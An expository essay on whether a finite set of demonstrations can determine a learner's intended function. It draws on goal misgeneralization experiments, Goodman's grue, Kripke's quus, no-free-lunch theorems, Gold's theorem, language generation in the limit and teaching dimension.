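# Can a Finite Set of Demonstrations Pin Down Intended Behavior?

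## What it would mean to pin down behavior

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program acquires a behavior from recorded examples rather than from explicit instructions. For example, a computer logs the road and the steering wheel while a person drives, or a clerk answers a few dozen sample letters the way all later letters should be answered. The record is finite, so the program will almost always have to act in some situations that the record doesn't include. Many different rules fit the record but prescribe different actions in those situations. Whether a record rules out all but the rule the demonstrator had in mind depends a good deal on what one means by "the rule".

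Suppose someone films a mouse in a hundred mazes. The walls and the mouse's starting square vary, but the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and the mouse always takes a shortest path to it. A learner that has only these films could equally well settle on "go to the cheese" or "go to the top-left corner". Both rules fit every step of every film, and they would fit another thousand films of the same sort, because they predict different behavior only when the cheese is somewhere else.

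The maze is a variation on one in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a simulated grid of 13 by 13 squares with walls placed at random. The mouse in that experiment learned from rewards rather than demonstrations. So did the mouse in an earlier experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), where the cheese was in the upper right corner. The ambiguity is the same whether the learner gets demonstrations or rewards.

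A *demonstration* is a recorded situation or input paired with the action or answer wanted there, so a film of the mouse contains one demonstration for each step. The *intended function* is the rule from situations to actions that the demonstrator wants the learner to follow everywhere, including in situations the demonstrations don't cover. For the mouse, it is "take the next step of a shortest path to the cheese". The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions the learner can consider. If the learner's input shows the walls and the mouse but not the cheese, then "go to the cheese" is not in its hypothesis class, whatever films it learns from.

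A function is *consistent* if it agrees with every demonstration given so far, as defined in Mitchell's (1997) textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*. A *rival function* is a consistent function that differs from the intended one on some input outside the demonstrations. Any input on which the two differ is a *distinguishing input* for that rival.

Not every maze with the cheese outside the corner is a distinguishing input. If the mouse starts at the right end of the top row, with the cheese halfway along the same row and no walls between them, both rules call for steps to the left until the mouse reaches the cheese. A maze where walls seal off the cheese completely doesn't distinguish the rules either, because no action is better than any other for reaching it. But if the mouse starts halfway down the left-hand column and the cheese is at the bottom, the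 intended function gives "down" and the corner rule gives "up". A single recorded step there excludes the corner rule, but not the rule "go to the cheese if it lies in the left half of the maze, and otherwise go to the corner", which needs its own distinguishing input.

### Environments, policies and rewards

In the maze, each action changes the situation in which the mouse must choose the next one. In problems of this kind, the *environment* consists of the states, the actions, the rules by which actions change states, and the discount factor, but not the reward. Amin and Singh (2016) use the word this way in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A state of the maze is an arrangement of mouse, cheese and walls. The actions are the four moves, each of which carries the mouse one square unless a wall or the edge of the grid blocks it.

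The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If the cheese gives a reward of 1, reaching it in d steps is worth γ^(d−1) to the mouse. With γ at 0.9, cheese five steps away is worth about 0.66 and cheese ten steps away about 0.39, so the shortest path is worth the most.

A *policy* is a rule giving the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. For example, "step up if the square above is open, otherwise step left" is a policy for the maze. A *reward function* assigns a numerical score to states or actions, and is the standard way to write down an agent's goal. The usual assumption is that the agent maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards, which is the reward at the first step, plus γ times the reward at the second, plus γ² times the reward at the third, and so on. For the intended goal, the reward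 is 1 for the move onto the cheese and 0 for every other move. For the corner goal, it is 1 for the first arrival in the corner and 0 for every other move.

### Three targets

A learner might aim to act correctly on inputs like those in the demonstrations, to act correctly on every input, or to recover the goal behind the actions. People easily confuse these aims because, in the filmed mazes, a mouse that achieves any one of them looks as if it has achieved all three.

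"Inputs like those shown" means fresh inputs from the same source, in the same proportions. Much of statistical learning theory aims for correct behavior on such inputs, usually allowing a small error rate. The corner rule makes no errors as long as the cheese stays in the corner. If one maze in a thousand has the cheese elsewhere, the rule fails in at most one maze in a thousand, and a test on a few hundred fresh mazes would probably miss the fault.

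Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Let α be the share of training mazes in which heading for the corner can make the mouse miss some cheese, and scale the rewards so that the total in any maze lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always heads for the corner then earns an average reward at most α below that of the best policy. Real training stops near the best policy, say within ε of it, so if α is no larger than ε, training may return the corner policy. The theorem shows that an excellent average on familiar inputs does not imply the right action on every input, but it does not establish which acceptable policy a given training method will find.

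The same gap appears with demonstrations in the strict sense. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3, first asking the user for the value of each unknown. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns. The dialogues fit both the rule "ask for each unknown, then answer" and the rule "ask for each unknown, but always ask something before answering". An expression with no unknowns is a distinguishing input for these two rules. On such expressions, Gopher asked redundant questions, such as what the value of 6 was, even though the prompt also included a written instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. Gopher behaved as intended on expressions with one or three unknowns, which were also absent from the examples, so unfamiliar inputs alone do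 not explain the redundant questions.

A learner can get every action right without knowing the goal. Amin and Singh draw a small grid with walls in which an agent takes a shortest path to a square x, wherever it starts, and stays there. An observer who sees the action in every square knows the whole policy and could copy it without a mistake. A large reward at x and none elsewhere would produce this policy, but so would a large reward at x and a smaller one at another square y, with the agent passing through y whenever some shortest path to x runs that way. The observer cannot tell these two explanations apart from the agent's behavior in this grid, but could with different walls. In one layout that Amin and Singh sketch, x is eleven or more steps away and y is at most four, so an agent with the second set of rewards goes to y instead of x.

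How much this matters depends on what "every input" covers. In the example it covers every square of one fixed layout. If it covered every possible layout and every effect the moves could have, little would remain unknown about the reward function beyond its unit and its zero point, which never affect what an agent does. A learner that will only ever walk the one layout does not need to know the goal. Amin and Singh point out that one may still want to know it, either to understand the agent or to carry its goal over into new settings. Knowing the goal is not enough to determine the actions, because a learner that knows the mouse is after cheese must still find a way around the walls.

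### How many functions fit

Rivals are easiest to count for functions that take n bits, each recording one yes-or-no fact, and return yes or no. For the mouse, the output might be whether to step left, and four bits might record whether the square to the left is open, whether the cheese is somewhere to the left, whether it is somewhere above, and whether a lamp over the maze is on.

There are 2^n possible inputs. A function gives one of two answers to each, and its answer to one input doesn't constrain its answer to another, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. A demonstration fixes the answer to one input and leaves the rest free, so repeating it rules out no more functions. After demonstrations of m distinct inputs with correct labels, 2^(2^n − m) functions remain consistent with them.

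With n = 4 there are 16 inputs and 65,536 functions. Ten demonstrations cover more than half of the inputs but still leave 2^6 = 64 functions. One is the intended function and the other 63 are rivals, some of which make the mouse's step depend on the lamp. An eleventh demonstration reduces the number to 32, and a fifteenth reduces it to 2. Only the sixteenth leaves a single function, and by then every input has been demonstrated.

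The ten demonstrations exclude 65,472 functions, but they don't make either answer more likely on any of the six inputs not yet shown. For every consistent function that outputs yes on one of these inputs, another outputs no there and matches it everywhere else. The 64 consistent functions therefore split evenly on each of the six inputs, 32 to 32, and a majority vote among them ends in a tie. Mitchell makes the same point about any learner that considers every possible function and has no preference among them.

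The problem gets worse with larger inputs. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 inputs, and a million distinct demonstrations leave 2^48,576 functions consistent with them. The mouse has four moves to choose from, so each input not yet shown multiplies the count by four instead of two. A 13 by 13 grid in which any square may hold a wall has about 7.5 × 10^50 layouts, which is too many to demonstrate even before counting the possible positions of the mouse and the cheese.

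### What the answer depends on

The count assumes a learner that considers every function and treats them all alike, which hardly any real learner does. In Mitchell's running example, the learner has to work out on which days a man named Aldo enjoys his water sport, given six attributes of the day such as the sky, the wind and the humidity. The attributes allow 96 different days. If the learner considers every function of the day, four demonstrations leave 2^92 of them, roughly 5 × 10^27. Mitchell's learner considers only the 973 rules that require particular values of some attributes and ignore the others, such as "sunny with a strong wind", and the same four demonstrations leave six. All six rules agree on some days that were not demonstrated, so the demonstrations settle whether Aldo enjoys his sport on those days without settling the function.

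But the guarantee that comes with a small class holds only if the intended function is in it. "Sunny or cloudy" is not among the 973 rules, so if that is what Aldo likes, three well-placed demonstrations leave the learner with no rule that fits them all.

A learner that has to answer for every day must choose among the six consistent functions by its own preference. One of Mitchell's algorithms always returns the narrowest consistent rule, though he remarks that it is unclear why the narrowest should be better than the broadest. For neural networks, Shah and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's leanings, known as inductive biases, and to accidents such as the random numbers from which training starts. Given the hundred films of the mouse, whether a learner ends with the cheese or the corner depends entirely on such preferences. A demonstrator who knows them may need far fewer demonstrations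 than the count suggests, or may discover that the learner favors the corner.

It matters just as much which mazes the behavior has to be right in. If they are only mazes with the cheese in the corner, far fewer than a hundred recorded mazes would have been enough. But if the behavior has to be right in every maze, none of the recordings help show whether the goal is the cheese or the corner, because the cheese was in the corner every time.

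That leaves the inputs that someone can demonstrate with correct answers. The answers have to be correct because a learner that discards every function in conflict with a demonstration will discard the intended one at the first wrong label, and later demonstrations cannot bring it back. The demonstrator may also lack access to the inputs that matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the mouse can train in mazes that tell the two goals apart, once someone or something has found them, and that the reward in those mazes is reliable. They concede that one may need other assumptions if no such maze is available before the mouse is deployed. If the cheese is bolted to the corner in every maze that the demonstrator can film, a learner that later follows it elsewhere does so because of its own bias toward that goal, not because of the demonstrations.

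## Why examples alone never single out a rule

In the filmed mazes, "go to the corner" fits the record by accident, because the cheese was always in the corner. One can also build a rival rule on purpose by taking any function that fits the demonstrations and changing its answer for an input outside them. The American philosophers Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke each built a famous rival of this kind, though they used it to make different points.

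### Grue and quus

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman defines the color word *grue* using a future time t. An object is grue if it is green and has been examined before t, or if it is blue and has not been examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the first hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined after t will be blue. Because the definition depends on when an emerald is first examined, no emerald has to change color for the hypothesis to be true.

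Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject the word, because which definitions mention a date depends on the words one starts with. Let *bleen* apply to things that are observed before t and blue, and to things that are not observed before t and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman concluded that the logical form of a generalization cannot settle whether its instances support it. His own criterion, which he called entrenchment, favors "green" because people have used it in successful predictions many times and "grue" hardly ever. That amounts to a preference among functions consistent with the examples, and it comes from the history of a language rather than from the emeralds.

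Kripke's example, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), concerns a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. The function x *quus* y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. The person answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, and a skeptic asks what makes 125 rather than 5 the answer that fits what the person has always meant by "plus". The person's past sums don't settle this, because they all fit both addition and quus. An explicit instruction such as "count the two heaps together" doesn't settle it either, because "count" can also be read in deviant ways. Nor do the person's dispositions, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add and because people are disposed to make mistakes.

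Kripke found this argument in Wittgenstein and took it to show that no fact about an individual determines which function they mean. Under his "skeptical solution," the community counts someone as meaning addition when their answers agree with everyone else's. Few commentators think that Wittgenstein held this view.

Goodman's puzzle concerns how the learner chooses between rules, whereas Kripke's casts doubt on whether the demonstrator has an intended function at all. Learning theory assumes that there is one. Even then, addition has infinitely many inputs, so for any finite record of sums, some function like quus matches every recorded sum but differs from addition elsewhere. A learner avoids choosing such a function only if its hypothesis class excludes them or if it prefers addition.

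### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning (1996) shows how much a preference can help in one special case, where every possible target function has the same weight. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that the functions that remain consistent then keep equal weight after any number of demonstrations. They split evenly on every input not yet shown, as the 64 functions of four bits did. If each input has k possible answers, any answer the learner gives agrees with exactly one in k of these functions.

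So every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen inputs, 1/k, which is 50% for yes-or-no problems and 25% for a mouse with four moves. A program that reverses every yes-or-no prediction of a respected method has the same average accuracy as the method itself.

The standard reply is that nobody learns under such a weighting. Giving all functions equal weight is like tossing a coin separately for each input, so the conclusion is more or less built into the premise. In their survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), von Luxburg and Schölkopf trace the result to this averaging over all possibilities. Goldblum and colleagues add, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems actually arise. Nearly all the weight in the theorem falls on functions without any pattern, unlike problems such as driving or answering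 letters. If a yes-or-no function is drawn under equal weighting and written as a string of bits, the chance that it has a description at least 11 bits shorter than the string is at most 1 in 1,024.

The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it leaves part of the theorem standing.

 

Wolpert returned to the theorems in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), where he writes a learner's expected performance as an inner product. It is the sum, over all possible target functions, of how probable each function is times how well the learner's guesses suit it. A learner can beat chance only if its preferences match the functions that tend to occur. This is still true when the learner uses data to choose its method. A scientist who tries several methods on held-out data and keeps the best is following a learning algorithm too, and so is a colleague who keeps the worst.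 Expecting the first to do better already assumes something about which functions are likely. A preference for simple functions is the best-known candidate for a good match.

### When nothing is marked as wrong

So far, each demonstration has excluded every function that gives a different answer. That works when only one answer is right, but a clerk can answer the same letter in many acceptable ways. The learner has to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable replies from a file that contains only examples of acceptable ones. A rule that permits every acceptable reply and some unacceptable ones fits the whole file, and adding more good replies would not exclude it.

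Linguists see the same difficulty in how children learn grammar. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes a child whose grammar allows every English sentence and also "Kicked Mary the boy". No correct English sentence the child hears contradicts that grammar.

E. Mark Gold formalized the problem in 1967. In his model, a language is any set of strings. The learner receives strings from the target language one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, and every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a language. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, after finitely many guesses, it always guesses the right language. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point. This standard is generous because the learner has unlimited time and eventually receives every positive example.

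Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. This result applies to the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize, and to the richer context-free languages (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*).

The proof needs only a small part of such a class. We can use numbers instead of strings, so that the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the set of all positive integers. An adversary chooses the examples as follows.

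1. The adversary shows 1 again and again until the learner guesses {1}. The learner must do so at some point, because an endless run of 1s is a legitimate presentation of {1}.
2. The adversary then shows 2 again and again until the learner guesses {1, 2}, which it must also do at some point, for the same reason.
3. The adversary continues with 3, then 4, and so on, moving to the next number only when the learner has guessed the current finite set.

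If at some stage the learner never guesses the finite set of numbers shown so far, the adversary keeps repeating those numbers, and the learner has failed on that set. If the learner always guesses it eventually, the adversary shows every positive integer. The target is then the infinite set, and the learner has changed its guess infinitely often.

Gold's proof applies to any learner, whatever its memory or biases, although Johnson lists several authors who took the theorem to concern an unbiased learner, or one that checks every conceivable grammar. A bias only affects which languages the learner fails on. A learner that always guesses exactly the numbers it has seen identifies all the finite sets but not the infinite one, while a learner that always guesses "all positive integers" identifies only the infinite one. Gold's theorem is therefore harder to dismiss than Wolpert's, which no longer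 holds once some functions are likelier than others. But Gold requires the learner to identify every language in the class exactly, under every order of presentation, including orders that no actual demonstrator would choose.

The obstacle disappears if the learner also sees numbers labeled as outside the set. It can guess "all positive integers" until it sees such a number, and from then on guess the smallest candidate that contains the members seen so far. Teaching sets with negative examples rely on the same fact.

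### Tell-tale sets

The difficulty of learning a class of languages comes from languages nested inside one another, not from the size of the class. Johnson notes that an infinite class is trivial to learn if no two of its languages share a sentence, since one sentence then identifies the language. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the condition that the nesting must meet for the class to be learnable.

A *tell-tale* for a language L is a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can safely guess L, because the target contains T and so can't be a proper subset of L. If the target isn't L, it has some string outside L, and that string will eventually appear and show that the guess was wrong.

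In the class whose languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the set {6} is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6. The only other languages that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2 and 3, and each of these contains every multiple of 6. In general, {k} is a tell-tale for the multiples of k. A learner that always guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far will identify any language in the class, because that divisor can fall only finitely many times. After seeing 12, it guesses the multiples of 12, and after seeing 12 and 30, it guesses the multiples of 6.

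Even here, the examples don't exclude rival rules. If the target is the multiples of 6, the rule "multiples of 3" fits every example the learner will ever see. The learner succeeds because it prefers the smallest set that fits. There is a good reason for this preference when all the examples are positive, because later examples can correct a guess that is too narrow but not one that is too wide. Mitchell found no such reason in his setting.

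The class in Gold's proof has no tell-tale for the set of all positive integers. Any finite set of positive integers has a largest member n, so it is contained in {1, 2, …, n}, which is a proper subset of the positive integers. The class would be easy to learn without the infinite language, because each finite language is its own tell-tale.

Every identifiable class has tell-tales. For a learner that is a computer program, Angluin showed that it suffices if some procedure can list the members of each tell-tale, even if the program cannot determine when a list is complete. A small change to a class can decide whether it is identifiable. Angluin studied patterns made of letters and of blocks that may repeat, such as an *a* followed by repetitions of *b*. The class is identifiable if each block must occur at least once, but not if blocks may also be absent and the alphabet has at least two letters.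 Lange and colleagues describe classes that a program can identify only if it sometimes guesses too large a language and later withdraws the guess, even though no example has contradicted it.

### Producing without identifying

A learner may not need to identify the target language. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) ask the learner to produce one new string at each step instead of guessing the language. The learner succeeds if, from some step on, every string it produces belongs to the target language and has not yet appeared among the examples. They assume that every candidate language is infinite, so new strings never run out.

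Their first example is the class of arithmetic progressions of integers, some of which run upward from a starting number and some in both directions. No learner can identify this class, because the set of all integers has no tell-tale. Any finite set of integers with smallest member a also fits inside the progression a, a + 1, a + 2 and so on. Yet producing new members is easy. A learner that has seen 4 and 10 can output 16, 22, 28 and so on without ever finding out where the progression starts or whether it has a start, because every progression that contains 4 and 10 also contains these numbers.

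Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in this sense is possible for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection that can be listed as L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The obvious method, generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples, fails if a larger language containing the target comes before it, because no example from the target can rule out the larger language.

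Their method looks for *critical* languages. A language is critical if it fits the examples and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that fits them. If the list is the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the learner has seen only the number 12, the critical languages are the multiples of 1, of 2 and of 12. The multiples of 3 are not critical, because the multiples of 2 come earlier and fit the example, but don't include every multiple of 3. If the target is the multiples of 3, an odd number such as 9 will eventually appear and eliminate the multiples of 2, and from then on the target is critical.

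The same thing happens on any list. Only finitely many languages come before the target, and any that doesn't contain the whole target is missing at least one of the target's strings. Once those strings have appeared, the target is critical and remains so, and any critical language further down the list is a subset of it. The learner therefore considers one more language at each step and generates from the last critical language it has found. After some point, that language is always a subset of the target, so everything the learner produces is valid, though the learner cannot tell when it has reached that point.

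### The price in breadth

Safety of this kind can make the output very narrow. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that outputs only powers of 10 when the target is the set of positive integers, which avoids all errors but leaves out almost all of the target.

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measured the loss by listing the strings of the target language in a fixed order and computing what share of the first n the generator produces before the adversary shows them. The *lower density* is the share that the generator can guarantee as n grows. For the 2024 method it can be zero, because the adversary keeps showing strings outside the generator's overly narrow guess. Kleinberg and Wei found a method that guarantees a lower density of at least 1/8, and in later work they raised this to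 1/2.

No deterministic method can do better than 1/2, even if it knows the language from the start, because the adversary can take half of every initial stretch by always showing the earliest string that neither side has used. Cai and colleagues reached 1/2 with a simpler method that waits exponentially long before considering languages further down the list. They also showed that a generator that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, about 63%, against an adversary who must fix the order of examples in advance.

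By this measure, a generator can achieve breadth while giving up only what the adversary takes. Under stricter measures, validity and breadth conflict again. An average over long initial stretches can hide gaps, and Kleinberg and Wei show in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) that the two conflict when breadth has to hold locally. If the generator must eventually cover every unseen string of the language and nothing else, Angluin's condition is again required in full, as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024). *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) gives strong impossibility results for generators that must produce a broad range of strings on time without errors, and finds that allowing sparse errors makes breadth possible again.

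### Having to answer

A generator that picks its own strings can stick to safe choices, but a driver or a clerk has to handle whatever comes up. Kleinberg and Mullainathan model this with prompts, which are opening strings that the learner must complete. Generation in the limit is still possible for every countable collection of languages if each prompt has infinitely many valid completions in every candidate language. But prompts remove any guarantee of success after a fixed number of examples, which a generator that picks its own strings does have when the collection is finite.

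For example, two languages might both contain every string that begins with *a*. Of the strings that begin with *b*, one language contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. A million examples that begin with *a* would fit both languages. A learner free to write any string can keep producing ones that begin with *a* forever, but a learner that has to continue from *b* can only guess which lengths are allowed. The prompt *b* is a distinguishing input, like the maze with the cheese at the bottom of the left-hand column.

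Acting acceptably is thus easier than identifying the rule when the learner has some choice about where it acts, or when more than one action is acceptable there. Addition allows no such freedom. Each pair of numbers has one correct sum, so a learner that gets every pair right has the intended function.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and may later give any correct answer. Earlier work assumed that the demonstrator's way of choosing answers came from a limited class. This can be a strong assumption, because if each of a thousand questions has two correct answers, 2^1000 different demonstrators all follow the same standard of correctness. The paper limits only the set of possible standards, and the number of demonstrations its method needs grows with the logarithm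 of the size of that set. The usual approach of training a model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible can fail in this setting. The paper's method comes close to the demonstrator's performance without learning which correct answer the demonstrator would pick.

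## How many chosen examples identify a function

In Mitchell's example, four recorded days left six possible rules for when Aldo enjoys his water sport. Someone who already knows the rule can do better by choosing the four days. Suppose the rule is "sunny with a strong wind". On the first day it is sunny and windy, the air and the water are warm, the humidity is normal, the forecast is steady, and Aldo enjoys himself. The second day is also sunny and windy, but the other four attributes have their opposite values, and he enjoys it too. A rule that fits both days can require at most sun and a strong wind. The third day repeats the first with rain instead of sun, the fourth repeats it with a weak wind, and Aldo enjoys neither. A rule must require sun to exclude the third day and a strong wind to exclude the fourth, so only one of the 973 rules remains.

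### Teaching sets

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this kind of choice into a measure of how hard a class is to teach. Shinohara and Miyano arrived at the same idea independently. A *teaching set* for a function f is a set of correctly labeled examples with which f is the only consistent function in the hypothesis class. Some functions in a class may need larger teaching sets than others. The *teaching dimension* of a class C is the size of the smallest teaching set for the function that is hardest to teach:

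TD(C) = max over f in C of min { |S| : S is a teaching set for f }

Given a teaching set for f, any learner that chooses a function in C consistent with the examples will choose f. The demonstrator therefore needs to know C but not the learner's preferences among its functions.

Thresholds are among the easiest cases. Suppose a clerk refunds the postage if a parcel was at least k days late, and parcels can be anywhere from 1 to 30 days late. If k is 10, two letters are enough to identify the rule: one about a parcel 9 days late, with no refund, and one about a parcel 10 days late, with a refund. Every other threshold gives the wrong answer for one of them. "Always refund" and "never refund" need only one letter each. The teaching dimension is therefore 2, and it would still be 2 if parcels could be up to a million days late. Letters picked at random would usually leave more than one threshold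 possible.

If there is no limit on how late a parcel can be, two letters still identify each threshold k, but "never refund" has no finite teaching set. Caro (2021) shows in *Undecidability of Learnability* that any finite file of refusals also fits a rule that starts refunding when a parcel is one day later than the longest delay in the file.

Rules like Aldo's are *conjunctions*: they require certain bits to have certain values and ignore the rest. Goldman and Kearns work through a conjunction on five bits that requires the first bit to be off and the second and fifth to be on. Their teaching set has five examples:

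- 01001 and 01111, both labeled yes. The two ignored bits take both values, so no consistent conjunction can require anything of them.
- 11001, 00001 and 01000, all labeled no. Each differs from the first example in one relevant bit, which shows that the rule requires that bit's value.

In general, a conjunction with r relevant bits out of n needs min(r + 2, n + 1) examples. The second term applies when every bit is relevant, because one positive example is then enough. Otherwise two are needed, because with only one the learner could add the requirement that an ignored bit keep the value it has in that example. At least r negative examples are also needed. With only r − 1, the learner could keep just one violated requirement for each negative example and drop the rest. The resulting conjunction has at most r − 1 requirements, so it differs from the original, but it still fits every example.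 With 20 bits there are about 3.5 billion conjunctions and over a million inputs, yet 21 chosen examples always suffice.

### Why a simple function can be the hardest to teach

Suppose a lock has n switches, each up or down. A working lock opens for exactly one setting of the switches, and a broken lock never opens. The hypothesis class consists of the 2^n functions that output yes on exactly one input, and the empty function, which outputs no on every input. A demonstrator can identify a working lock with one demonstration, by setting the switches correctly and letting the learner see it open. To show that a lock is broken, the demonstrator has to try all 2^n settings, because any untried setting might open it.

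With four switches, the class has only 17 functions, but its teaching dimension is 16, the same as for the class of all 65,536 functions of four bits. The function that needs 16 examples is "never", which is about as simple as a rule can be.

The size of a teaching set depends on which other functions are in the class, not on how simple the function is. This class contains 2^n functions besides the empty function. Each differs from it on one input, and no two on the same input, so each example excludes only one of them. Goldman and Kearns point out that a function never needs more examples than there are other functions in its class, since one example is enough to exclude each. They also prove that when a class is this hard to teach, removing a single function, here the empty function (the broken lock), reduces the teaching dimension to 1.

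The same thing happens to conjunctions if the class also contains a self-contradictory one, which requires some bit to be both on and off. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, note that teaching this function takes all 2^n inputs. Orderings behave similarly. *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders* (2026) applies teaching dimension to demonstrations in a language model's prompt, where each demonstration shows whether one item ranks below another. Nine demonstrations are enough to teach a complete ranking of ten items, because the rest follows by transitivity. Teaching that no item ranks below any other takes 90, because each ordered pair could be the one exception.

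Anyone who wants to show by example that a rule has no exceptions faces this problem if the learner thinks any single input could be an exception.

In other classes, one example can exclude many rivals at once. Suppose that for any two functions in the class, the class also contains the function that outputs yes exactly on the inputs where they differ. Goldman and Kearns show that any example that excludes one rival then excludes at least half of those remaining, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class.

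### Teaching dimension and VC dimension

Statistical learning theory measures a class differently, by its *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs the class shatters. A class *shatters* a set if its functions produce every possible pattern of yes and no on it. The locks have VC dimension 1, because no function in the class outputs yes for more than one setting. The number of random examples a learner needs to be approximately right on fresh inputs from the same source is roughly proportional to the VC dimension. The locks are therefore easy to learn approximately from random examples, even though they are very hard to teach exactly.

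The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. If each function has an input on which only it outputs yes, one example is enough to identify any function, however much the functions vary on other inputs. Goldman and Kearns build a class this way with a teaching dimension of 1 and a VC dimension equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions, the maximum for a finite class of that size.

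In an infinite class, a function may have no finite teaching set even when the VC dimension is 1. In *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015) consider the functions "is x smaller than q?", with one function for each rational number q and rational inputs x. The VC dimension is 1 because no function in the class labels the larger of two numbers yes and the smaller no. Yet none of these functions has a finite teaching set. In any finite set of examples for q, the largest number labeled yes is below q, and the infinitely many rational thresholds between that number and q also fit the examples. In the refund example, where thresholds were whole numbers of days, only "never refund" lacked a finite teaching set.

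### The cost of finding a teaching set

Even when a small teaching set exists, it may be hard to find. Each input excludes some rivals, and the demonstrator wants the fewest inputs that together exclude all of them. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. A greedy demonstrator, who always picks the input that excludes the most remaining rivals, finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. But the greedy method needs a list of the rivals, which can be too long to write out even when each rival has a short description.

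Short descriptions do not guarantee small teaching sets either. In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) proved that the teaching dimension is exponential for functions expressible by short formulas that use only "and" and "or". He also proved that computing the size of the smallest teaching set is NP-hard for a natural geometric class, the functions that output "yes" only for points on the correct side of both of two boundaries.

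Caro proved that no algorithm can decide, for every computable class, whether the teaching dimension is finite. His proof takes any computer program and builds a class from it. Functions in the class may answer anything on inputs smaller than the number of steps the program runs for, and must answer no on all later inputs. The teaching dimension is K if the program stops after K steps, and infinite if it never stops. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. The question is undecidable even for a single function. For example, the threshold function that changes from no to yes when the program stops has a two-example teaching set if the program stops and no finite teaching set otherwise. Proofs are still possible for particular classes, like those above, but a demonstrator has no general test to run first.

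### A learner that expects help

Someone who watches a friend try one switch setting and fail to open the lock would probably conclude that the lock is broken, because a friend who knew the right setting would have shown it. Zilles and colleagues use the single-points class to make this argument. If the learner can count on a helpful teacher, one negative example is enough to identify the empty function, instead of 2^n. A learner that reasons only from the number of examples, as in an earlier model by Balbach, needs two. It knows that one example is enough for any working lock, so it concludes from a second that the lock is broken.

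*Recursive teaching*, which Zilles and colleagues introduced, turns this reasoning into a procedure that works for any finite class:

1. Find the functions with the smallest teaching sets. They form the first layer.
2. Remove them and compute teaching sets again, now only against the functions that remain. The easiest of these form the next layer.
3. Continue until no functions are left. The largest teaching set used along the way is the *recursive teaching dimension*.

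Among the functions consistent with the examples, the learner returns the one in the latest layer. In the single-points class, the working locks form the first layer, and each needs one example. Once they are removed, only the empty function remains, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1.

*Preference-based teaching*, a model from Gao and colleagues, makes the learner's ranking explicit. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) describes the model. The learner has a fixed order of preference over the functions, and the intended function only has to be the one it most prefers among those that fit the examples. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples needed under the best possible order. If the learner prefers "broken" to every working lock, the broken lock needs no examples and each working lock needs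 one, so the dimension is 1 again. For finite classes, the dimension always equals the recursive teaching dimension.

A learner that prefers narrower conjunctions needs only two examples, however many bits there are. In the five-bit example, the positive inputs 01001 and 01111 are enough, because the narrowest conjunction that fits both is the intended one. This preference is justified if the learner knows that the teacher varies every irrelevant bit, since any bit that stays constant must then matter.

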